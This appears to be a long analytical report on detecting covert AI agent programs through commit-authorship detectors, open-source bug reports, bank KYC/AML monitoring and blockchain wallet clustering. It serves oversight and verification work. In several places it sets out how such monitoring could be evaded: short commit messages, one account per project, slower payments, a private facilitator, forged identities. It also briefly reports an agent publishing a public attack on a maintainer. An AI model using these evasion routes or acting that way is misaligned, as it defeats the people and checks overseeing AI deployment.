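AgenTag scored an F1 of 0.89 on a sample in which agents wrote half the pull requests. If it misclassified agents' and people's pull requests at the same rate, it would catch 89% of agents' and wrongly flag 11% of people's. If agents wrote only 5.9% of pull requests, its precision at those rates would be about 34%.

Horikawa and colleagues found a population with that share, but studied commits instead of pull requests. They collected 7,837,946 commits to 1,226 established repositories from one period before language models, one after their arrival, and one from June 2025 to August 2026, when coding agents were widely available. They labeled agent commits by their signatures, removed the signatures, then trained detectors on some repositories and tested them on others. They left out Codex because their rules couldn't identify its commits.

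The test set had 2,704,768 commits, of which agents wrote about 160,000. The best detector, which weighs the words in the commit message and the changed lines, reached an AUC of 0.859. It caught 49.7% of the agent commits, with a precision of 33.2%. These figures imply that it flagged about 240,000 commits, about 80,000 by agents and 160,000 by people, and missed about 80,000 agent commits.

The implied false-alarm rate is about 6.3%, and it would have to fall to about 0.35% for the detector to reach 90% precision at the same catch rate. Looking only at the most suspicious commits doesn't solve the problem. With another detector, which used measurements such as message length, only 31.6% of the commits in the top 1% of scores came from agents, and they made up about 5% of all agent commits. A more capable general model didn't help much either. OpenAI's gpt-6-sol, given 16 examples, ranked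 a smaller sample about as well as the trained detectors.

Some of the apparent false alarms may be correct, because commits were labeled "human" if they had no recognized signature. If agents secretly wrote 5% of these commits and the detector caught half of those, about 63,000 of the 160,000 apparent false alarms would be correct flags, and precision would be close to 60%. Nobody knows the real share of unsigned agent commits, so 33% is best read as the precision against the available labels.

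A verifier would get far lower precision because most agent commits are lawful. If 1,000 of the 160,000 agent commits came from a covert program, the detector would flag about 500 of them. These would make up roughly one in 480 of the 240,000 commits it flags.

### Message length, new agents and later months

Most of the signal came from how much the agents wrote. In a typical repository, Claude Code's median commit message had 73 words, compared with 10 for people. When Horikawa and colleagues compared commits from the same repository, language and month with similar message lengths and change sizes, the measurement-based detector's AUC for Claude Code fell from 0.786 to 0.543, close to guessing. An operator could remove much of the signal by asking the agent for short messages. People's messages have also become longer since coding agents arrived, so the difference may shrink even if no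 operator tries to hide an agent.

Detectors did worse on agents that weren't in their training data. For each test, Horikawa and colleagues left out one agent, along with every repository where it appeared. The measurement-based detector's AUC was 0.702 for Claude Code and 0.706 for Copilot. The word-based detector, which had been the best on known agents, reached 0.524 and 0.630. The measurement-based detector's AUC was at least 0.89 for Cursor, Devin and Google's Jules, but this may be because those agents write long messages like Claude Code's. The test also had only 75 commits by Devin.

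Even a reasonable AUC can be misleading, because using the detector requires choosing a threshold, the score above which it flags a commit. With the threshold that worked best on the known agents, the measurement-based detector caught 0.5% of Claude Code's commits. An investigator looking for a secret agent would have the same problem, because they would have no examples of its commits to set the threshold with.

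Performance also changed over time, but it didn't steadily decline. For Copilot, a detector trained only on June 2025 data had an AUC of 0.83 in July 2025, 0.61 in May 2026 and 0.78 in August 2026. The drop coincided with fewer Copilot commits carrying the standard "Initial plan" line, which suggests that the detector relied partly on that template. For Claude Code, AUC stayed between 0.67 and 0.78, but the detector never caught more than 9.1% of Claude Code commits in any later month. Retraining on newer data helped with Claude Code but made no clear difference for Copilot.

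The same frozen detector shows how much precision depends on the base rate. Its precision for Claude Code rose from 2.8% to 32% over the test months, while Claude Code's share of the test commits grew from 0.3% to 10.8%, but its ability to rank commits did not clearly improve. Someone tracking only precision might have thought the detector was getting better.

### Bug reports and security reports

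Agents and chatbots also write reports about other people's code. The best-documented case is curl, a file-transfer program with an estimated 30 billion installations, according to its founder, Daniel Stenberg. During 2025, curl received so many worthless AI-written security reports that on February 1, 2026, it stopped paying rewards for reports.

The worthless reports then largely disappeared, and better ones replaced them. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that almost every security report now involved AI to some degree, and that 15% to 16% of reports described real vulnerabilities, at least as high a rate as before AI reports became common. By late May the project was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary*. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and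 the Linux kernel, told him they had noticed the same trend.

Stenberg recognizes AI reports by their wording and level of detail, and by detailed duplicates that he thinks people wouldn't have written independently. He has plenty of experience, but nobody has measured how often he is right. His evidence doesn't distinguish an agent that searched the code and wrote the report from a person who found the flaw and had a chatbot describe it. Reporters rarely say which model they used, and Stenberg says the project doesn't care.

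Duplicate submissions could interest a verifier more than wording does. If two accounts submit the same obscure flaw with the same explanation, they may be using the same tool, but this is only weak evidence that they share an operator.

Operators of a covert program looking for flaws to exploit would have every reason not to report them, so projects would receive no bug reports from it. Reports that do arrive are more likely to reveal a program whose operators want credit or are testing their agents on real software.

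### Rules that require disclosure

Projects can require contributors to say when they have used AI. curl added a question about it to its report form. According to LWN, a news site for free-software developers, Stenberg said in a talk that this worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting they had used AI. He also banned people who used AI, but they could return the next day with a new account. Public shaming worked somewhat better but did not stop the reports.

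A dispute over an open-source media player shows how hard such a rule is to enforce. A contributor submitted a pull request that added 8,770 lines across 95 files and had no agent signature. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, and more than 240 users endorsed his comment. The contributor said he had used AI only for autocompletion. Horikawa and colleagues, who describe the case, conclude that the available evidence can't settle who was right.

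They recommend that maintainers require a trailer and have the project's automated tests check for it. They also want agent makers to record authorship in signed data that survives later editing. The tests can confirm that a trailer is present, but a missing trailer, like a missing signature on a web request, doesn't show whether an agent did the work.

### Tracing code to a covert program

Even a covert program that keeps its own code private might send fixes to public software it depends on, or test its agents on real projects. Agents can also act in public without being told to. One wrote a public attack on a maintainer of matplotlib, a Python plotting library, and agents being tested at AI laboratories have published software packages.

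If such a program used an ordinary product, recognizing the product would not distinguish the program from the tens of thousands of developers in AIDev. If it used a private agent, the verifier would have no labeled examples of that agent's code.

Bursts of activity might be another clue, because an agent can work much faster than a person. Li, Zhang and Hassan describe a developer who submitted 164 pull requests in three days with an agent, after submitting 176 in the previous three years without one. That is about 340 times the earlier daily rate and strong evidence of automation, but this developer was using the agent openly, and many other customers could do the same.

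A burst of contributions across unrelated projects would be more unusual. Suppose a new account fixes bugs in 60 projects over one weekend, in six programming languages and with no common purpose. Few people could do this by hand. A scripted bot could open 60 pull requests, but older bots mostly make one type of change, such as updating a software dependency, and post comments from a template. If the account also answers reviewers' objections and revises its code to address them, a model is probably choosing the actions.

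A security company scanning popular software, or a student trying out a new agent, could produce the same burst of activity across projects as a covertly deployed agent. In one case Stenberg describes, curl's maintainers had to work through 45 AI findings at once. They judged five to be vulnerabilities, 36 to be ordinary bugs and the rest to be mistaken. Neither Ghaleb nor Horikawa and colleagues tested bursts across projects, so there is no false-alarm rate for this signal, and any rate measured now would probably rise as more people use agents.

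An operator can also avoid a visible burst of contributions by using a separate account for each project. An investigator would then have to connect 60 accounts that each made one contribution. Similar wording or timing might suggest a connection, but confirming it would probably require login records from GitHub.

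## Bank and payment monitoring of accounts run by agents

Banks have to identify their customers, whereas anyone can register on a code repository under an invented name. If a covert program's agents pay through a bank or card company, that company probably has better evidence of the operator's identity than any website does. Its evidence that an agent is involved is much weaker, and it monitors accounts for criminal money, which a covert AI program may not be using.

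### From opening an account to a suspicion report

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks establish who holds an account, and anti-money-laundering (AML) monitoring examines the account's activity. Most countries base their rules for both on the Recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing.

| Step | FATF Recommendation | United States | European Union |
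|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer | 10 | Customer identification rule | Customer checks under the 2015 AML directive |
| Find who owns or controls a company | 10 and 24 | Owners of 25% or more, plus one person in control | Owners of more than 25%, or whoever controls it by other means |
| Rate the risk and monitor the account | 1 and 10 | AML program rule | Ongoing monitoring under the directive |
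| Report suspicion | 20 | Suspicious activity report | Report to the national financial intelligence unit |
| Analyze the reports | 29 | Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) | National financial intelligence units |

EU countries apply the directive through their own laws. A single EU regulation is due to cover most of these duties from July 2027.

A US bank starts by collecting a customer's name, address and identification number. It must check these until it has a "reasonable belief" that it knows the customer's true identity, a standard that *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses in connection with companies run by AI. If the customer is a company, the bank also asks for its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026), most domestic companies have been exempt since March 2025 from reporting to a separate federal register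 of beneficial owners, but foreign companies must still report. The bank's file may therefore be the best record of who is behind a US shell company.

The bank then rates the customer's risk from factors such as its business, location and expected turnover. In April 2026, FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that administers these rules, proposed changing them in *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026). BDO, an accounting and advisory firm, interprets the proposal to mean that banks should give more attention to high-risk customers and less to demonstrably low-risk ones. A small domestic company with genuine papers and ordinary suppliers would probably count as low-risk, and a covert program could easily set one up.

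Once the account is open, software checks its payments. Some checks are fixed rules, for instance that deposits shouldn't exceed three times the turnover the customer declared. Others are statistical models that score how unusual a payment is for that customer. When a payment breaks a rule or scores above a set limit, the software raises an alert. An analyst then reviews the account's history, may question the customer, and either closes the alert or escalates it.

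A US bank generally has to file a suspicious activity report within 30 days if a transaction of $5,000 or more seems to involve illegal funds. It must also report a transaction that has no apparent lawful purpose, or is out of character for the customer, if it can find no reasonable explanation. The bank may not tell the customer about the report.

The report goes to a financial intelligence unit, which looks for patterns across banks and passes leads to investigators. FinCEN, for example, linked 33,904 reports to $12.7 billion in suspected digital-asset scams, according to AMLP Forum's *FATF reports progress in strengthening global defences against money laundering*. Combining reports may become easier in Europe, where the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority has submitted a common format for suspicion reports to the European Commission (Pincovski, 2026, *Veridox raises USD 6.5 mln seed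 round*).

### An invented shop run by agents

Suppose an AI developer tests whether its unreleased agents can run a business and hides the tests from its regulator. It sets up a US company, Fernhill Templates, to sell website designs. An employee, Ruth Adler, applies for a bank account and a merchant account, which would let Fernhill take card payments.

Adler supplies Fernhill's registration papers and her own passport, all genuine. The developer has many investors and no individual holds 25% of it, so the ownership form names Adler as the person in control and lists no owners. The form doesn't show that the developer owns Fernhill, though a careful bank might ask for a chart that does. The bank rates Fernhill as low-risk, with expected sales of $30,000 a month.

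Adler gives the agents her login. They answer customers, issue refunds, buy advertising and pay freelance designers. The bank's monitoring raises no alerts for two months. In the third, sales reach $95,000. At 3 a.m. one night, the agents decide to have the designs tested, and within 35 minutes they add 140 new payees through the bank's website and send each $60. Two rules raise alerts, one for turnover above three times the declared figure and one for a burst of payments to new payees.

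The analyst would recognize the pattern. FATF's *Horizon Scan*, a paper on AI and financial crime approved in October 2025, lists signs that financial intelligence units associate with deepfake fraud. They include rapid payments to newly opened accounts, unusually high volumes, one device serving several parties, and a network address that doesn't match the customer. Fernhill's file has at least two of these signs, including the mismatched address, because the session came from a data center instead of Adler's home or office.

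The analyst calls Adler, who explains that Fernhill pays its testers automatically. Adler also sends the invoices and test results. Everything matches, so the analyst closes the alert. By then the bank has recorded most of what an investigator would want to know, but it has no reason to tell anyone.

| Record | Evidence of automation | Evidence of the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Session data | A new payee every 15 seconds; a data center address | The account with the cloud company that rented out the address |
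| Payment timing | 140 payments in 35 minutes, at night | None |
| Device | A cloud browser instead of Adler's laptop | The same device logging in for other companies |
| Mandate | The agent and its limits, if anyone created one | The person who authorized it |
| Identity papers | None | Adler, and perhaps the developer |
| Funding and payees | Little | Fernhill's first deposit, from the developer; suppliers the two share |

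Payment timing is poor evidence that a model is operating an account, because ordinary payroll software can pay 140 people in one second. The session data are somewhat better evidence, since payroll software normally uploads a file instead of working through the bank's web pages, though a scripted bot could also navigate those pages.

A mandate would be the clearest evidence of an agent. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a staff note from the International Monetary Fund (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), describes it as a cryptographically verifiable record of who may act, within what limits and under what conditions. But the operator has to create it, and Fernhill's agents use Adler's login instead. Banks may therefore have to recognize agents by their behavior. According to *Northern Trust deploys AI onboarding agent* (Pincovski, 2026), the vendor Feedzai has expanded one of its products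 to detect AI agents in bank accounts. With such a tool, the analyst could have learned that an agent had probably used the account, but Adler's explanation would still have been acceptable.

### How many alerts lead anywhere

The best-known US figures on alerts are from 2017. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large US banks, surveyed 19 institutions and published the results in 2018. The institutions had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one report for every 25 alerts. At the banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of reports. Together, these figures suggest that roughly one alert in 600 led to a follow-up, but the estimate is imprecise because the 4% is a median across banks. The institute wants lighter rules, so its choice of measures warrants some caution.

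People in the industry often call the other 24 alerts false positives, but the survey doesn't give the false-alarm rate a verifier would need, which can't be calculated without the number of accounts. It is closer to a loose measure of precision, because several alerts can lead to one report, and a report records a bank's suspicion, which may be wrong. Investigators may also use a report without ever contacting the bank.

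FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. If a covert program triggered 20 of them, they would make up one in every 230,000 reports. An investigator who had a company's name could find them with a simple search, but one who only suspected that a program existed would have little chance of finding them.

### Why lawful spending rarely raises suspicion

Fernhill's money came from investors and customers and went to designers, advertisers and testers. The bank was looking for proceeds of crime, payments to people under sanctions, and fraud. A covert AI program might break an AI treaty without involving any of these.

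AMLP Forum also reports that AI-linked fraud cases counted by UK police rose from 193 to 956 in 2025/26. These counts have a similar limit, since they could include a scammer using a cloned voice but would leave out an agent that lawfully runs a shop.

To a bank, an agent acting for a verified customer looks like that customer. Davidovic and Tourpe point out that most payment rules require each order to be traceable to the account holder or a legally recognized agent. When software logs in as the customer, the bank records the instruction as the customer's. They also say that traditional fraud models rely on patterns of human behavior and become ineffective when agents start the payments. A model trained on human sessions might flag agents as unusual for a while, which would help a verifier. As more customers used agents, the bank would probably have to retrain the model to ignore them, or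 its analysts would get more alerts than they could review.

To avoid alerts, a program's operators could have its agents make payments more slowly. FATF worries that criminals will train software on normal transactions, such as payrolls, until their own payments look statistically ordinary. Fernhill would find this easier because most of its payments are ordinary.

### Following owners, funders and suppliers

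Financial records are much more useful once an investigator has a suspect. Bank files connect an account to a legal person, and payments connect that person to others. If the developer had set up 12 companies like Fernhill with accounts at different banks, none of those banks would see the whole group, but the developer's own bank would see the payments to each company.

Suppose the developer pays 400 companies in a year, 12 of which are its fronts, and an investigator tests all 400 for automated activity. If the test catches 90% of the fronts but also flags a fifth of the ordinary suppliers, because many businesses automate their payments, it would flag about 88 companies, including 11 fronts. Only 12% of the flagged companies would be fronts, but investigators could check all 88 by hand for shared directors, devices, addresses and suppliers. The same test would be useless if applied to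 every business in a country, because it would flag too many to check.

FATF describes a bank whose monitoring flagged a company for abnormal transaction volumes, timings and amounts. The bank asked for photographs of the company's premises, and image analysis found that the background closely resembled a counterfeit document from an earlier high-risk customer. The bank was looking for fictitious businesses, but a verifier could compare documents from suspected front companies in the same way.

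A covert program that opens an account with genuine identity documents can be traced to an employee and perhaps to the developer. Using false documents, or paying a stranger to pose as the owner, makes the program harder to trace but gives the bank an ordinary reason to be suspicious, because criminals do the same. However, forged identities and those that mix real and invented details do get past these checks, and a well-funded program could buy good ones.

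The developer could also send the money through several companies in different countries. FATF revised Recommendation 16 in June 2025 to make cross-border payments easier to trace and to clarify the responsibilities of each bank along the way, according to Plenitude Consulting's *FATF Publishes 2024-2025 Annual Report* (2026). An investigator would still need each country to share its reports and records.

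### What regulators have said about agents' payments

Financial regulators' statements about agents mostly concern crime, consent and liability. FATF warns of laundering operations that agents run with little human oversight, rerouting payments in real time to avoid scrutiny. In one scenario, agents make small purchases, gamble online and move money between accounts when the risk is lowest. In another, they handle payments through hundreds of accounts held by recruits. FATF says that several of its scenarios draw on real cases but does not identify them, so the scenarios are better evidence of what officials fear than of what agents have done. It places agents under Recommendation 15, which requires institutions to assess the risks of new technologies.

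FinCEN's 2026 proposals affect agents indirectly. In June, FinCEN and four banking regulators proposed requiring companies that issue payment stablecoins (digital tokens meant to hold a steady value) to identify their customers (*Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program*, 2026). This could matter because several payment schemes for agents use stablecoins. An issuer would be able to identify whoever bought coins from it directly, but not necessarily an agent that received them later.

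Aldasoro and Desai (2025) gave ChatGPT's reasoning model simulated payment problems and found that it could keep a cash reserve and put urgent payments first without special training. Their paper, *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, was published by the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, but it gives their views, not the bank's. The paper suggests that companies will have good reasons to let agents manage their payments. If they do, the fact that an agent runs an account will become poor evidence of covert activity.

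The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said in March 2026 that it would consider whether regulation needs to change for payments made by agents, according to Payment Expert's *FCA 2026 payments regulatory priorities report* (2026). A Treasury consultation that ended on October 6 asked about authentication and liability, as Buckingham Capital Consulting's *FCA regulatory priorities for payment firms 2026* reports. UK and EU rules require "strong customer authentication" for many electronic payments, typically a password plus a code or fingerprint. The law firm Pinsent Masons thinks these rules suit agents poorly because the rules assume a person starts each payment. If the UK gave agents their own way to authenticate, bank logs would distinguish declared agents from people, but an agent using its owner's login would still be logged as a person.

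Liability is unsettled too. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, published in December by the British security institute RUSI, discusses who should bear the loss when a fraudster tricks an agent into paying. Whichever party has to pay will want logs showing whether an agent was involved, so a liability rule might produce better records for investigators than a reporting rule would.

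The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) has gone into more detail with SAFR, a framework published in July 2026 that covers what an agent may do, how an institution checks each action beforehand, and which records it keeps afterwards. SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026). Fintech News Singapore describes it as a guide for financial institutions authorizing agents to start payments or submit trading orders, among other things. An inspector could use such records to see that a model chose a payment. But the records would come from institutions that had adopted SAFR, and Fernhill's bank didn't know there was an agent to record.

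*Compliance-Aware Agentic Payments on Stablecoin Rails* (See and Tan, 2026) also proposes a design for agents' stablecoin payments, with safeguards meant to keep working when no person is watching each payment. See and Tan work at MAS and another Singapore agency, but the views are their own.

### Know-your-agent checks and their critics

Know-your-agent proposals would extend know-your-customer (KYC) checks to the agent software. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes five checks, which include establishing who operates the agent and which legal person is behind it, what it can do, what it has permission to do, and who can stop it or reverse its actions. The checks would continue after approval because an agent's tools or model may change. An American Banker opinion article, *AI agents are going to test the limits of bank compliance*, proposes a similar program of identification, due diligence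 and ongoing monitoring.

Companies have begun to try out know-your-agent systems. MetaComp, a Singapore financial firm, launched a framework in April 2026 that covers an agent from deployment to retirement (Blockhead, *Singapore's MetaComp rolls out AI agent governance framework for financial institutions, regulators*, 2026). By November, Visa, the business-payment companies BILL and Billtrust, and J.P. Morgan's Kinexys were running pilots (Daly, *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud*, 2026). Another proposal, KYAPay, puts verified identity claims and payment details into a single token, so that an agent can sign up for a new service and pay in one step. Each token would link an agent to its owner and a purchase, so a verifier could learn a lot from it.

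Critics doubt that checking an agent's credentials shows who is responsible for it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, argues that a system may confirm that a key or account is valid without establishing whether the intended agent used it or whom the agent was working for. The same problem arose with Adler's login, which the bank authenticated correctly every time while recording the wrong actor.

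*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that knowing who is acting doesn't show how reliably they act, and that agent platforms issue identifiers in incompatible formats. A verifier collecting know-your-agent records from ten companies might have to reconcile ten kinds of identifier. A single dominant scheme would avoid that, but *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns against letting the agent ecosystem become a "walled garden".

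*How to Count AIs* proposes giving agents a legal identity through special companies called A-corps. An agent would sign its transactions, and the other party would check the signature against a registry. This would help attribute the activity of agents that belong to an A-corp, but a developer running a secret test would use an ordinary company instead.

The most useful change for a verifier might be a simple addition to banks' terms that requires business customers to say whether software that chooses its own actions can operate the account. Fernhill would then have to disclose its agents or lie. If it lied and the bank's software detected an agent, the analyst would have grounds to ask Adler for an explanation and could no longer close the alert just because the invoices matched.

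## Tracing cryptocurrency wallets controlled by agents

A covert program can avoid a bank's questions by having its agents pay in cryptocurrency. No bank then has a file on the account, but anyone can read the payments on a public blockchain, even years later. Investigators' long-standing methods for grouping blockchain accounts by owner also work on accounts that agents use. It is much harder to tell an agent's account from an ordinary trading bot's.

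### Wallets without a bank

A blockchain address works like an account number. An ordinary address has a private key, a secret number used to sign transfers, and whoever has the key can spend the money held there. Software can generate a key and its address in a fraction of a second without anyone's permission. An agent with access to the key can therefore hold and spend money, and the network verifies each signature without identifying the signer.

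Other addresses are smart-contract wallets, in which a program stored on the blockchain controls the funds. The program can impose rules, such as setting a daily spending limit or requiring a second signature. An investigator can often read these rules and see which other addresses have power over the wallet.

Agents usually pay in USDC, a stablecoin worth about one dollar. Circle, which issues USDC, can freeze an address, but anyone can create one without its approval.

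*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) disputes the claim that having a wallet makes an agent autonomous. Whoever runs the agent's server can still shut it down, and software could already use ordinary financial services. So an agent with a wallet has an operator, but the wallet doesn't identify them.

### Paying for a web request with x402

Suppose an agent wants a weather forecast from a website that charges a tenth of a cent. Under the x402 protocol, the site answers the agent's request with the payment terms and the web's long-unused status code 402, "Payment Required". The agent signs an authorization for that amount and sends it back. A company called a facilitator submits the authorization to the blockchain and pays the network fee, known as gas. The site then sends the forecast. A card payment would be impractical because the fee would be about 300 times the price. *The Web4 Agent Economy*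 (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives Stripe's standard US fee as 2.9% plus $0.30.

The blockchain records the payment but not the web request, so only the seller may know what the agent bought. It also doesn't mark the transfer as an x402 payment. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had to infer which transfers were x402 payments on Base, a blockchain built on top of Ethereum, by counting authorized USDC transfers submitted by any of 30 known facilitators. If a covert program ran its own facilitator, its payments would look like any other authorized transfer.

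### Registering an agent with ERC-8004

Operators who want others to find their agents can register them under ERC-8004, a standard that launched on Ethereum in January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes its three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number, an owner address and a link to a file describing its services. The reputation registry collects ratings from clients. The validation registry is meant to hold independent checks of an agent's work, but it wasn't running on the main networks as of mid-May.

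An agent's entry can also include a payment address. Changing the address requires a signature from the new one, which is good evidence that the agent's operator controls that wallet. The standard doesn't require the operator's legal name, though. As with signed web requests, a verifier could use the registry to exclude declared agents, but a covert program would not register.

### How investigators join addresses

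The best-established method groups Bitcoin addresses that one party probably controls. A Bitcoin payment can combine money from several addresses but needs a valid signature for each, so one party probably holds all the keys. If addresses A and B fund one payment, and B and C fund a later one, the method groups all three together. Meiklejohn and co-authors used this common-input rule in 2013, and *Safeguarding the Evidential Value of Forensic Cryptocurrency Investigations* (2019) calls it the safest and most effective of the clustering rules.

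The rule fails when several people deliberately combine their payments in one transaction, called a CoinJoin. A single CoinJoin could merge the address groups of all its participants. *Increasing the Efficiency of Cryptoasset Investigations by Connecting the Cases* (2023) removed CoinJoins before grouping addresses linked to fraud, and avoided other rules because they produce too many false positives. One of the riskier rules is used to identify the sender's change. If the bill above came to 0.6 bitcoin, the remaining 0.1 (less the fee) would probably go to a new address belonging to the payer, but the blockchain doesn't label it as change.

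An ordinary Ethereum transfer comes from a single address, so there are no inputs to compare. Investigators can look at deposits to exchanges instead. *Tutela* (2022) explains that an exchange typically gives each customer a deposit address and forwards the funds it receives there to its main address. If two wallets pay into the same deposit address, they probably belong to the same customer. Exchanges don't publish these addresses, so Tutela looks for addresses that forward nearly the same amount they received to an exchange within a set time.

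This rule can go wrong when agents pay suppliers. If a freelance designer gives clients her exchange deposit address, the rule could put every client who pays her into one group.

A shared funder can also link wallets to one operator. Ling and colleagues found that one operator, lnpay, had 337 wallets, each initially funded with exactly $40 or $50. These wallets made 31.6 million payments to one address, which sent 98% of the money back to the original funder. A shared funder alone would have been weaker evidence, because companies that manage wallets for customers' agents also top them up from one treasury. Ling and colleagues therefore put most weight on whether the money reaches anyone outside the group of wallets.

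Gas can also reveal who funded a wallet. A new Ethereum wallet normally needs ether for gas before it can send tokens, and the operator often supplies it. With x402, the facilitator pays for gas, so this clue is missing, though the wallet still needs a source of USDC.

Timing and volume can link addresses too. Three wallets that had made millions of payments to themselves stopped within the same two seconds in November 2025. Nine addresses that submit x402 payments each handled between 3.24% and 3.26% of the total. Ling and colleagues conclude that one facilitator was spreading its traffic evenly across them, since independent companies would be unlikely to have such similar shares.

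### Five wallets and one withdrawal

In this invented example, an investigator finds the following transfers on a public blockchain:

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| Day 1, 09:00 | An exchange sends 500 USDC to wallet F |
| Day 1, 09:04 to 09:06 | F sends 100 USDC to each of wallets A, B, C, D and E |
| Days 1 to 10 | The five wallets buy data and computing from 30 sellers |
| Day 11 | A, B and D send their remaining money to address X, which forwards it to the exchange's main address within minutes |

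Wallets A, B, C, D and E all received equal amounts from F within two minutes, which links them to F and to one another. A, B and D are also linked through address X, which behaves like a customer's deposit address. Only the funding links C and E to the others.

F might instead belong to a wallet service with five unrelated customers. Suppose the investigator considers a single owner and a wallet service equally likely before seeing the evidence from day 11, and that three of the five wallets share a deposit address in 30% of single-owner cases and 1% of wallet-service cases. The shared address then raises the probability of a single owner from 50% to about 97%. The investigator would have to estimate the 30% and 1% from real cases, but the example shows how much a second, independent link can strengthen the case for a single owner.

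If the exchange had sent 100 USDC directly to each wallet, those transfers would not have been enough to link the wallets. An exchange funds huge numbers of unrelated customers from the same few addresses, so Ling and colleagues don't merge wallets just because they share an exchange as a funder. Unless the wallets later shared a deposit address, only the exchange's internal records would show that one customer had made all five withdrawals.

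None of this shows that a model made the purchases, because a person with five wallets or a script with a list of items to buy could leave the same transfers.

### How much agent activity is artificial

Ling and colleagues counted 136.7 million x402 payments, worth $44.1 million, on Base between September 2025 and June 2026. They sorted the payments by whether the money stayed within a group of linked wallets.

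| Where the money went | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Back to the same wallet, or around a completely closed group | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| To another wallet in the same linked group | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| Outside any group they could identify | 15.0% | 29.1% |

Only the payments in the first row are certainly artificial. The second row could include a wallet company's internal bookkeeping for real customers. Some of that row's groups are supported by only one kind of evidence, and if those groups were wrong, the first two rows' combined share of payments would fall from 85% to 72%.

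The payments in the third row may not be genuine either. A classifier trained on human judgments rated 88% of the payers as behaving like manufactured ones, but Ling and colleagues warn that the judgments may be biased, since real agents also make small, regular, automated payments. They could trace only $187,861 of the payments to services in the main public catalog. They estimate the genuine market at between that figure and $20.3 million.

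Operators have a reason to inflate payment counts, because public rankings use them to order services. Facilitators also paid the gas, which Ling and colleagues estimate at about $356,000 for all 136.7 million payments. On January 1, 2026, the largest facilitator started charging a fee, and activity began its largest sustained fall of the period. Some large groups of wallets shut down around the same time, so the fee may not be the only cause.

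Jin and colleagues counted another 11.6 million payments on Base in the 30 days to early August, averaging 5.5 cents. They call this an active payment market, but they didn't test for money moving in circles. They found five sellers for every buyer, while in Ling and colleagues' data, payers outnumbered recipients four to one. The way people use x402 may have changed, or an operator may have started spreading its payments across many new addresses.

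The payments in *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) varied even more. One x402 payment contract on Base handled $108,700 in December 2025 and $326 in March 2026.

The ERC-8004 registries are similarly inflated. Xiong and colleagues found 173,473 registrations on three blockchains by May 13, 2026. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description file that listed at least one service. Nearly half of the agents on Ethereum came from bulk registrations. Some platforms register agents on behalf of others. An account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 agent identities on Base and transferred nearly all of them, so the first owner of an identity may not be the agent's operator.

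The ratings are worse, since Xiong and colleagues flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as Sybils (accounts that look independent but seem to act under common control). Posting a false rating typically cost less than six cents.

By August, Jin and colleagues had counted 386,665 registered identities on 26 blockchains. Their totals for Ethereum and Base are lower than Xiong and colleagues' totals from May, so the two studies presumably count registrations differently. A verifier shouldn't treat the 386,665 figure as the number of working agents.

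The artificial payments could also make a covert program's payments harder to find. If the program had made 10,000 x402 payments on Base during the period Ling and colleagues studied, they would have been about one in every 13,700 such payments.

### Agents and trading bots

Software traded on blockchains long before language models could. Some bots look for pending trades and place their own just before or after them to profit from the price change. Others buy new tokens as soon as they go on sale. *Detecting Financial Bots on the Ethereum Blockchain* (2024) reviews several ways to find such bots, including timing analysis and machine learning. These methods can help show that software operates a wallet, but not that the software uses a language model.

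*SoK* calls bots that follow fixed rules "programmatic traders" to distinguish them from agents that use language models. However, the difference is in the software, and a blockchain records only the resulting transactions.

*Population-Calibrated Graph Screening at 835-Million-Address Scale* (Korolev, 2026) presents the closest thing to a detector, a method that scores addresses by their position in a transaction network. One of its two categories is called "ai_agent". When set to flag 0.1% of all Ethereum addresses, it caught 78.5% of the known addresses in that category, and when set to flag 0.01%, it caught 28.8%.

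Despite the category's name, this result measures how well it finds automated addresses, not AI agents specifically. Korolev explains that the category exists because so much blockchain activity comes from programs competing for trading profits, and that it separates automated addresses from criminal ones. A high score is therefore better evidence of automation than of an AI model. Flagging 0.1% of Ethereum's 323 million addresses would also produce about 323,000 flags, and the known positives it caught would make up about 2.4% of them. Korolev says the share of false positives among the rest is unknown because nobody has labeled those addresses.

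Nobody seems to have published an accuracy figure for separating model-driven wallets from trading bots. Measuring this accuracy would require a large set of wallets whose operators had confirmed what runs them. The ERC-8004 registry could be a starting point. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) lists the owner wallets, and any available agent wallets, for the first 10,000 registrations. But so many registrations are placeholders that researchers would have to check each one.

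Even with good labels, agents' transactions may look too much like those of ordinary bots to tell them apart. Jin and colleagues examined 605 wallets linked to registered agents that offer tools to other software. Of these, 445 had sent transactions in 2026, mostly to move tokens, approve their use or trade them, as ordinary bots do. About half of the transactions were calls to programs that they couldn't classify.

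Payment times aren't much help either. On websites, the pauses between an agent's actions helped identify its model, but with x402 a facilitator submits the payment, so the recorded time includes the facilitator's delay. Ling and colleagues found that payers of catalog services were much more active at some hours of the day than others, while the manufactured payers were active around the clock. This suggests that many of the catalog payers serve people and are active when those people are awake, but a covert research program could also run all night.

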